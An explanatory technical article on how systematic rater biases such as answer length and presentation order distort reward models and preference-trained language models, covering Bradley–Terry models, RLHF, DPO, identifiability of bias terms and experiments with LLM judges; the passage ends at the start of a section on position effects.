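# Learning from pairwise human comparisons when the errors are systematic

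## Pairwise comparisons, random noise and systematic bias

Learning from pairwise comparisons means estimating the quality of items from many judgments of the form "this one is better than that one". Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Food scientists use it in tasting, and chess ratings use a closely related formula. Developers of language models use it to train their systems. People called raters or annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

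Raters make both random and systematic errors. A tired rater may press the wrong key, but such slips favor each answer equally often, so they largely cancel across many raters. Raters may also consistently favor the longer answer, for example, or the one they saw first. Adding more raters who share that bias does not remove it.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Raters use a scale from 1 to 10 differently, which makes scores less informative than they look. One rater may never go above 7 while another never goes below it, and the same person may grow harsher during the day. Asking raters to choose between two answers instead removes much of this variation. If a rater adds two points to everything, the additions cancel because the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Anything that raises one answer's score more than the other's does not cancel.

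In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested numerical scoring against pairwise comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to give numbers or to compare pairs of items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparison and 46% for numbers, with median times of 84 and 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 29% and 31%, and "error" meant disagreement among participants, since no tagline is objectively best. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so comparisons give better final estimates only when their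 noise is low enough to compensate.

For language models, another reason to use comparisons is that people find it much easier to choose between two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had earlier relied on the same asymmetry to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds.

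### The models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves. The same observer, looking twice at the same two handwriting specimens, may choose differently. Thurstone concluded that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and he spaced his psychological scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. Let S₁ and S₂ be the typical positions of two specimens on the scale, s₁ and s₂ the spreads of their fluctuations, and ρ the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. His law is then

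S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where x₁₂ is the observed share of choices for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. In the simplest version, his Case V, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so that the first specimen wins with probability Φ((S₁ − S₂)/(s√2)), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

Thurstone had already considered influences other than quality. He noted that a generous mood raises an observer's judgment of both specimens at once, which makes ρ positive. When he extended the law from one observer to a group, he called the normal distribution a safe assumption unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen".

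The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to sensory testing, where judging a few samples at a time is easier and limits fatigue. Each item has a positive worth, and an item wins with probability equal to its own worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Taking logarithms of the worths turns this into the form that machine learning uses. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b,

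P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The log-odds that a beats b equal a's score minus b's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Ernst Zermelo used the same formula for chess in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They add that the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve usually give very similar fits. The choice between the two therefore matters little for bias.

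Two limits of the Bradley–Terry model matter more. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so only differences between scores are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. And since every item has one place on one line, the model cannot represent a cycle in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c, and c tends to beat a. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, compare this to rock–paper–scissors. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his tasting data. Where it did not, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and he suspected that this had swayed the judgments.

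### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into a trained language model in stages. Developers usually begin with a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. They let it produce pairs of answers and collect raters' choices. From these they train a reward model, a network that gives any answer to a given prompt a score r. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which under the Bradley–Terry model means maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of

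log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Reward modelling is harder than rating chess players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public arena in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each model. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to estimate its score, so the network has to infer the score from features the answer shares with others. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. If winners tend to be longer, whatever the reason, length or something correlated with it receives a positive weight.

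The last stage adjusts the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. Write π₀(a) for the probability with which the starting model produces answer a, and π(a) for the same probability after fine-tuning. The objective is to maximise the average of r(a) under π, minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, a measure of how far the two distributions lie apart. The KL coefficient τ sets the strength of the restraint. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution:

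π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In practice developers approach this optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization, which changes the model in small, bounded steps.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), solved the equation above for the score: r(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + τ log Z. For two answers to the same prompt the term with Z is identical, so it drops out of the difference, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

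P(a beats b) = σ(τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − τ log(π(b)/π₀(b))).

Every quantity on the right is a probability that the language model computes, so developers can train the model directly on the recorded choices with an ordinary classification loss. (The DPO literature usually writes β for τ; here β has another meaning, defined below.) DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so biased choices still affect it, but it has no separate reward model that someone could inspect for bias.

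### Random noise and systematic bias

Sun and colleagues spell out what has to be true of raters for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. Suppose that a rater perceives each answer's score plus a personal deviation, and picks the answer that comes out higher. If the difference between the two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula results; if it follows a normal distribution, Thurstone's does. Sun and colleagues call these deviations "bias", but in their model they behave as noise, because the distribution of their difference has its centre at zero. Take away that centring, so that the difference favours answer a by a fixed amount on average, and the formula changes to

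P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + b).

The letter b denotes the second answer in r(b), but on its own it denotes the bias term, measured in log-odds. The bias term is positive when it favors answer a and negative when it hurts answer a.

Random noise consists of errors that weaken a true preference without pushing it in any particular direction. It can pull a 70% majority towards 50% but not below, and it leaves two equally good answers at 50% each. In the simplest case, a randomly chosen fraction ε of the labels is reversed. A true share p then becomes ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which stays on the same side of one half as long as ε is below one half. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that the rater has a 10% chance of answering uniformly at random, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. Other researchers multiply the score difference by a rationality parameter β,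 giving σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). A low β describes an inconsistent rater, and β = 0 describes one who chooses at random.

Systematic bias is a repeatable shift in choices caused by something other than the quality being measured. If a bias of size b favors one of two equally good answers, that answer is chosen with probability σ(b), and collecting more labels estimates this probability more precisely without removing the bias. No positive β can produce this shift, because multiplying a difference in quality by a positive number never changes its sign. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to a fixed β in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* because it treats every deviation as uniform noise, while cognitive biases push people in predictable directions. In their experiments, which used constructed labels instead of human raters, the biased answer beat the correct one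 in three out of four pairs by default, whereas random noise alone could at worst have produced an even split.

A small calculation shows how the effects of random noise and systematic bias differ. Suppose answer a is better than answer b by a true gap of 0.5. In the first case, raters choose by the Bradley–Terry model without further error. In the second, 20% of their labels are flipped at random. In the third, no labels are flipped, but raters penalise a for being shorter, with a bias of b = −0.8. The table also gives the gap a reward model would learn if it fitted this pair exactly, and the probability that a majority of independent votes goes to the better answer.

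| | Choices for the better answer | Learned gap | Better answer wins among 11 votes | Better answer wins among 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further error | 62% | 0.50 | 80% | 99% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 57% | 0.30 | 69% | 93% |
| Shift of −0.8 | 43% | −0.30 | 31% | 7% |

Flipping makes the data less informative, but extra votes still recover the correct ranking. The learned gap stays too small, though anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for that. Under the shift, extra votes increase certainty in the wrong winner. A shift of this size reverses only comparisons where the true gap is smaller than 0.8. Had the true gap been 1.5, the better answer would still have taken 67% of the choices.

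Fine-tuning then enlarges the difference. By the formula for π, a learned gap multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/τ). With τ = 0.1, for example, the true gap would multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 148. The gap learned from the flipped labels would still multiply those odds by 19, but the gap learned from the biased labels would divide them by about 20.

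Flipping a fifth of the labels is a realistic assumption. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which presents a method for learning from crowds, cites an earlier study in which people giving this kind of feedback erred in 12% to 37% of cases. It simulates crowds with similar error rates, using a random β and a separate rate of accidental errors for each user. However, an error rate alone does not show how many of the errors are in the same direction.

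### What the bias can depend on

The term b can depend on the answers, on the presentation, on the rater or on the session.

An item-level bias depends on a property that each answer carries into every comparison it enters. The standard example is length, where the bias is c(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)), with ℓ(a) and ℓ(b) the lengths of the two answers and c the change in log-odds per extra unit of length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features were unevenly spread between the chosen and rejected answers in human preference data, which allows a reward model to use these features as shortcuts.

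A comparison-level bias depends on how a particular comparison was presented. If raters favour whichever answer they read first, the bias b equals the position effect κ when answer a comes first and −κ when answer b comes first. This advantage is not a property of either answer, and swapping the order reverses it. Fang and colleagues note that sports statisticians have long added a term of this form for home advantage.

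A bias can also be specific to one rater. One person may keep choosing the more confidently worded answer when asked to judge only accuracy, while colleagues do not. If other raters are equally biased in the opposite direction, the pooled labels look merely noisy, even though every rater is biased. The pooled labels are biased too when most raters share the same bias.

Session effects come from what the rater saw, did or felt before or during the comparison. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under long strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and it raises their probability of making a certain choice by δ, the average probability of that choice rises by f times δ. If a fifth of the labels are affected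 and the shift is 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, this adds 0.12 to the learned gap, however many labels there are.

Shared conditions also make raters' judgments correlated, which is easy to mistake for bias. This correlation makes the average less certain but does not shift it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The two researchers chose all these values for illustration and collected no ratings, so the effect of strain on preference labels remains a hypothesis.

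### Bias, taste and the choice of a standard

Raters can disagree without being wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats preference ambiguity as a separate problem from label noise, giving the case where one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. Here the score r itself differs between people. Bradley and Terry's first paper includes an example in which two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs on three diets. Each diet took part in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge chose the first diet once and the other two seven times each, while the second judge chose the three diets seven, five and three times. When the results are pooled, the totals are 8, 12 and 10, and there is almost no evidence of a difference between diets (a chi-square of 1.07, where significance at the 5% level needs 5.99). The test for disagreement between the judges gives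 8.30, a result that would have been missed if one judge's preferences had been treated as noise around the other's.

Raters may also really like the feature that looks like a distraction. A longer answer can be better because it contains a needed warning or a worked step, and a preference for it then belongs in r, not b. There is a length bias only if raters favor longer answers more than the improvement in quality justifies. Their choices depend on the sum of the two effects, and for some biases no amount of comparison data can separate them.

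Calling a leaning a bias therefore requires a standard outside the recorded choices, and the theory of comparative judgment does not supply one. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, that there can be no objective criterion for the correctness of a judgment, only proportions of similar judgments. Shah and colleagues could count errors in most of their tasks because those tasks had measurable answers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities. Few requests to a language model have answers that can be checked this way.

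Horter and colleagues use as their standard the preferences a person would express without the bias. This is close to what someone would choose on reflection, and it fits a rater who, after a second reading, agrees that the longer answer only repeated itself. It is harder to apply where reflection changes people's values or leaves them divided. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual assumption that stated preferences match raters' long-term objectives, which may also differ from what they would say after five more minutes of thought. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared preference models with the majority of human raters and found conflict in 39.4% of evaluations. Anyone can observe what the majority chose, but this standard treats a bias that most raters share as correct. Two analysts can therefore agree on every recorded choice and still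 disagree about b, because one of them counts the raters' fondness for detail as part of quality.

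## When comparison data can reveal a bias and when they cannot

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias tied to a fixed property of the answer, such as its length. Comparisons can, however, measure a preference for whichever answer comes first.

### An exact ambiguity

Suppose that three things are true. Each answer has a quality r(a) of its own, which may take any value. Each answer has a feature x(a), say its length in hundreds of words, that stays the same in every comparison. And raters choose by the Bradley–Terry model with an item-level bias of strength c and a position effect κ, so that when answer a comes first

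P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + c(x(a) − x(b)) + κ).

Now take any number δ. Add δx(a) to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the bias coefficient. The log-odds become

[r(a) + δx(a)] − [r(b) + δx(b)] + (c − δ)(x(a) − x(b)) + κ = r(a) − r(b) + c(x(a) − x(b)) + κ.

The terms with δ cancel, so every choice probability is unchanged. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prove that comparisons identify only κ and, up to a constant shared by all answers, each answer's apparent quality, r(a) + c·x(a). They do not identify r or c separately.

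A small example shows how much this leaves open. Answers A, B and C are 100, 200 and 400 words long. With position effects set aside, raters choose B over A 62% of the time, C over A 69% and C over B 57%. Each of the three rows below reproduces these percentages exactly.

| Assumed bias per 100 words | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | C |
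| c = 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| c = 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | A |

A more flexible bias term does not help. If the bias followed a curve h(x) instead of a straight line, the same argument would hold with δh(x) in place of δx.

Statisticians can check whether a bias can be separated from the answers' qualities before collecting any choices. They write each comparison as a row of numbers, with one column per answer (1 for the answer shown first, −1 for the other, 0 for the rest) and one column for each suspected bias. If a bias column is a weighted sum of the answer columns, changing the estimated qualities can reproduce the bias's effect exactly, so the choices can't reveal it. The column of length differences is such a sum, with the lengths as weights. Xu and colleagues had 32 columns for a pool of 30 answers, but only 30 of the columns were independent. One dimension is lost because adding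 a constant to every quality changes nothing, and the other because of the length column. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) states the condition for separating any number of bias terms from the qualities, and gives a difference between item attributes as a simple case that fails it.

### Why a position effect escapes

Comparison data can reveal a bias toward the answer shown first because the same two answers can be shown in either order. If g is the apparent gap between a and b, and κ is the position bias, the log-odds that a wins are g + κ when a comes first and g − κ when it comes second. Half the sum of these log-odds is g, and half their difference is κ. If a wins 70% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so g and κ are both about 0.42.

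κ can sometimes be identified without showing every pair in both orders, although doing so is the surest way. In one of Yan's simulations, each pair was compared only once, and the lower-numbered item had the advantage. An item in the middle of the list therefore had the advantage in some comparisons and the disadvantage in others. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores stayed inaccurate no matter how many items there were, but adding a term for the advantage removed most of the error.

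The order has to vary in the right way. If a developer always shows the new model's answer first, position becomes a fixed property of each answer, and the data cannot separate κ from quality, just as they cannot separate the effect of length. Preference datasets for language models carry a related risk because most answers appear in only one comparison. Randomizing the order solves this. With a random order and no position effect, the answer shown first should win half the time on average, whatever the answers' qualities.

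### Reward models that can represent length

A neural reward model computes all scores from the text with one set of weights, rather than fitting a separate score to each answer. This shared structure determines c only if the network cannot produce the score r(a) + δx(a) whenever it can produce r(a). A network that reads the whole answer can estimate its length, so the flat direction remains, at least to a close approximation.

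A developer might add an explicit length term c·x(a) to the network's output, train both parts together, and then discard the length term, hoping to keep only quality. But training fits only the sum of the two parts, so the recorded choices fit equally well however the length effect is split between them. The split depends instead on starting values, learning rates and any penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, the network's score is a weighted sum of features that include length. The explicit term then duplicates the length feature, and the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients.

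Withholding length from the network would make c identifiable, but only by assumption. The explicit length term would then capture anything correlated with length that the remaining features miss, including any real benefit of a fuller answer. DPO has the same ambiguity because the language model can add δx(a) to its score, τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(δx(a)/τ) and rescaling. Correcting for length during training therefore requires an assumption about quality that the comparisons cannot provide.

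### Experiments with fifteen LLM judges

Xu and colleagues studied the problem with fifteen LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. They built pools of 30 answers to a request for an accurate and informative overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half the answers, chosen almost independently of quality, each statement also had an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. The feature x indicated whether an answer had these clauses. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per pool. Five answers in each pool were fully correct, and the researchers measured recall, the share of these five that ranked in the top five by fitted score.

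With the cheaper judges, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked elaborated answers too high. Adding the bias term raised recall from 50% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Recall rose by 20 to 32 percentage points for five judges, although only two of them had enough pools for the gain to be statistically significant on its own. Stronger judges, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already had a recall of 100%, so the correction could not improve it, though some of these results rest on a single pool. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favoured the plain answers, the correction lowered recall from 93% to 87%.

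The correction worked for five judges even though c is not identifiable, and the reason lies in the prior, the distribution of plausible values that the analysts set before seeing any choices. Their prior pulled the qualities and the bias coefficient towards zero. Where the choices favor no value of c over another, the prior alone decides. Write q(a) for apparent quality, N for the number of answers, λ for the strength of the pull on the qualities and v for the prior variance of c. The estimate is then approximately

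ĉ = λN·Cov(q, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/v).

With many answers, this estimate approaches Cov(q, x)/Var(x), the slope of apparent quality on the feature. Since apparent quality is r + cx, that slope equals c + Cov(r, x)/Var(x). The estimate is right if real quality is uncorrelated with the feature, and Xu and colleagues built their pools to meet this condition. If better answers tend to be more elaborate, the method counts part of their quality as bias and removes it.

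The researchers also measured the flatness directly, in 48 pools judged by four open-weight models. They fixed c at a series of values up to 1 above and below the estimate, refitted everything else each time, and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model explains the choices. It changed by 0.0000 in every pool, whereas a 95% confidence interval conventionally ends where it has dropped by about 1.9. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra comparisons added no information about c. This result had to follow from the algebra, which holds for any set of choices, whether people or models made them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer "no theorem that would surprise a psychometrician". They object to the common practice of reporting corrected scores as if the comparisons had measured the bias.

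### When the correction helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues tested how much correlation between quality and the feature the correction can tolerate by varying that correlation while simulating a judge with a known bias. The correction helped steadily less as the correlation grew, and it began to do harm near 0.45. That threshold is specific to the simulation, and in other configurations it ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the size of the pool. It rose from 0.22 to 0.60 as the true bias grew from 0.5 to 3, because a stronger bias does more damage if left uncorrected. It rose from 0.22 to 0.52 as the pool grew from 15 to 60 answers. The choice of prior made little difference.

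Some existing datasets can reveal a bias and others cannot. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Some of its subsets pair a good answer with a worse one that looks attractive. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people preferred it 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. In the subset of ordinary pairs, where the judge and people favored longer answers about equally often, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. However, the correction was fitted to the human labels themselves. The results therefore show that the judge's preference for length was spurious in the first subset, but they don't test whether comparisons alone could have revealed that.

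The result was the opposite on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored by people. Longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, and correcting for length without using those scores reduced recall from 52% to 43%. Recall also fell on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 tends to reward detail, so its ranking may contain the bias that the correction removes.

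### Trusted labels

An analyst can measure the bias by also collecting choices from people who do not have it. If they choose by quality alone, their log-odds for a over b are r(a) − r(b), and subtracting these from the biased judge's log-odds leaves the bias, c(x(a) − x(b)). For example, if the judge picks the longer answer 73% of the time and trusted experts pick it 62% of the time, the log-odds are 1.0 and 0.5, so the bias for that pair is 0.5. This assumes that the experts and the judge are equally consistent. If the experts are more consistent (have a higher β), the analyst needs pairs with different length gaps to separate consistency from bias.

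Measuring a bias this way takes many labels. With evenly matched pairs, the standard error of a log-odds estimate is about 2/√K for K labels, or 0.32 for 40 labels and 0.1 for 400. Xu and colleagues therefore use the trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction, which is simpler than measuring the bias. They apply it only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

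The rule was tested on 60 pools, with the labels drawn 100 times in each. With five labels it switched on a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. Since only 60 pools were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule was much less reliable at switching on useful corrections, doing so 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with forty. In the pools where the correction was useful, recall was 61% without it, 85% when it was always applied, and 76% when the rule decided using forty labels.

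Whether comparisons reveal a judge's bias depends on who supplies the labels the judge is checked against. Xu and colleagues suggest a few human comparisons or a stronger LLM judge, but either source may share the bias. If experts favor long answers as much as the judge does, subtracting their preference for length from the judge's leaves zero, and the bias is mistaken for a response to quality.

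### The same content at two lengths

The other remedy changes the answers instead of the raters. Xu and colleagues wrote each set of statements in a terse and an elaborated version and gave both versions the same quality parameter. When the two versions of one answer meet, the qualities cancel, and the log-odds that the longer one wins when shown first are

c(x(long) − x(short)) + κ.

Showing the pair in both orders separates κ from c. The earlier trick with δ no longer works, because the amount added to the same quality would have to equal both δx(long) and δx(short), which is possible only if δ is zero.

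The four open-weight models also judged these pools, and the researchers analyzed the same choices in two ways. One analysis gave each version its own quality, and the other tied the two versions' qualities together. The table shows how much the log-likelihood varied as c moved across the same range as before.

| Contents in the pool | Comparisons | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
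| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

Once the versions have the same quality, more comparisons add information, and c can be estimated without a prior. A strong prior on the qualities still pulls the estimate towards zero, but the analyst can reduce this ordinary shrinkage by weakening the prior or collecting more data.

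The method relies on the rewrite leaving quality unchanged. This held by definition in the Moon pools, where quality meant the count of true and false statements and the extra clauses contained neither. It is harder to achieve with real answers, because some of the extra length may be useful. If the longer version is better by an amount u, the comparison yields c(x(long) − x(short)) + u, which again mixes bias with quality. With a true bias of 0.3 and a real improvement of 0.2, the analyst would report a bias of 0.5 and later subtract too much.

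Even so, the pairing replaces an assumption about all answers with one that people can examine pair by pair. They can list what one version contains and the other lacks, which is straightforward for facts about the Moon but much harder for advice or a story. Asking them which version is better would not help, because that is the judgment that may be biased. Xu and colleagues did not have people check whether rewritten answers were equally good in any of their experiments.

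Length bias also depends on how an answer is lengthened. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of answers of equal quality, it preferred the elaborated answer every time but penalized obvious padding. A coefficient measured with one style of rewriting may therefore not apply to answers that are long for other reasons.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

A similar problem appeared earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior p(R), including all the person's mistakes. Even an observer who knows the behavior perfectly cannot determine R from it alone, because any reward function fits the behavior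 when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behavior.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that the simplest pairs include absurd ones:

- a person who wants nothing and whose planner just outputs the observed behavior
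- a person who wants exactly what they do at every moment and carries it out perfectly
- a person who wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails completely

Any pair of planner and reward that explains the behavior can generate it, so the behavior cannot require a much longer program than the pair does. Once the behavior is given, each of the absurd pairs takes only a few more lines of code, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation. By the same reasoning, reversing both the reward and the planner gives an equally good explanation of almost equal complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's wishes from their opposites.

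These results assume a programming language in which the extra code takes only a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation has to include, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the observed behavior does not determine who is right.

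The Bradley–Terry model fixes most of the planner in advance, so comparison data leave far fewer explanations open than behavior does when the planner is unknown. The reversed explanation is still possible, since changing the sign of both β and every score leaves σ(β(r(a) − r(b))) unchanged but describes a rater who reliably picks the answer they like less. Analysts exclude it by requiring β to be positive, which is uncontroversial. Separating quality from a length bias also requires an assumption that the data can't test, but a far more disputable one. Simplicity favors setting the bias term c to 0, but that assumes raters want all the length they reward, much like assuming that people want exactly what they do.

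### Learning the bias from behavior

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people who moved through small grid worlds to collect rewards. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged their chance of slipping. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer what each simulated person wanted. They scored the inferred wishes by how much reward an optimal planner would earn by following them, as a percentage of the maximum.

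Avoiding the impossibility result required additional information. One version of the network was first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, which play the same role as trusted labels, and it reached 89% of the maximum on average. Another version had no known rewards but started out imitating a perfect planner, and it reached 86%. Assuming perfect planning instead gave 67%, and assuming random noise gave 80%.

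Without either kind of help, the network reached 3%, yet it predicted behavior better than the helped versions did. In new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that began near perfect planning. A model can therefore predict choices well and still be almost entirely wrong about what the person wants, so a good fit to held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model has separated quality from bias.

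The neural network also did worse than an exact mathematical model when the planner was perfect. The exact model recovered 98% of the maximum, while the network that had seen known rewards recovered 87%. The exact model also did better than this network on biased planners that made no random errors. When biased planners did make random errors, the exact model's score could drop as low as 9%.

### The cost of a wrong model

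Treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise can leave an observer worse off than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the prior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They used small random environments with 64 possible reward functions and computed exactly what an observer should conclude from the behavior. A short-sighted person, for example, walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the observer concludes that they do not care much for the larger one.

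Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knows the bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In their simulation, rational drivers behaved the same way whether or not they liked speed, while a short-sighted driver who liked speed started a bad overtaking maneuver, which revealed the preference. The observer needs a precise model of the bias to gain from it in this way. However, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still led in many cases to better conclusions than treating the person as rational apart from random noise.

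Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong inferred reward. Their worst-case example is artificial, since it changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition on how behavior depends on the reward, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, measured by KL divergence. Results from simulations and a spacecraft-landing game were consistent with this. For the game, they trained a model to imitate ten human players and found that the reward estimate improved as the assumed player became more like the imitation.

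If the assumed length coefficient c is wrong by δ, each quality gap inferred from comparisons is wrong by δ times the difference in length, so a roughly correct assumption gives roughly correct qualities. Hong and colleagues could check how close the assumed model was because they knew the true behavior and the true reward in their simulations. But an analyst who has only comparisons cannot check this, because every value of c fits the data equally well.

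### Why fitting β does not repair a directional error

A popular compromise is to keep the noisy-choice model and fit its rationality parameter β to each person or type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this by fitting β to people's feedback on a known goal, then using that β to infer unknown goals. With simulated people whose only errors were random, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with some systematic biases. When simulated people were short-sighted and also overweighted intense moments, the fitted β cut the loss from 37% of the achievable reward to 11%, while a correct model of the biases would have cut it to 5%. It did not help when simulated people were optimistic. Fitting β also improved inference from short-sighted comparisons over part of the range tested. In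 a study with seven human participants, it helped when they had to steer through a grid with slippery controls, but made no difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

These gains arise mostly because a lower β gives each choice less weight and keeps the learner closer to its prior, which limits the damage from any kind of error. This is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

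Treating raters as less reliable does not correct the direction of their errors. Suppose that in every calibration pair one answer is better by 0.5, and that raters add 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer. They choose correctly 79% of the time when the longer answer is better and 43% of the time when the shorter one is. If both cases are equally common, they are right 61% of the time overall, and the best-fitting β is 0.86, which makes them look slightly inconsistent but unbiased. Applying this β to new pairs gives an inferred gap of 1.51 when the longer answer is better and −0.35 when the shorter one is, although the true gap is 0.5 in both cases. Dividing the log-odds by β slightly increases the size of both estimates, and the second still favors the worse answer.

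The calibration data contained the information needed to fix this. The log-odds of a correct choice were 1.3 when the longer answer was better and −0.3 when the shorter one was. The bias is half their difference, 0.8, and the true gap is half their sum, 0.5. Fitting a length term to the calibration choices recovers both numbers, whereas fitting a single β averages the two cases.

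## Position effects

The order in which a rater reads two answers can change which one they choose. Showing the answers in random order keeps this bias from favoring any particular answer, but it also makes the better answer's lead look smaller than it is. This reduction is negligible for a bias of the size reported for human raters but severe for some LLM judges.

### From product tests to a formula

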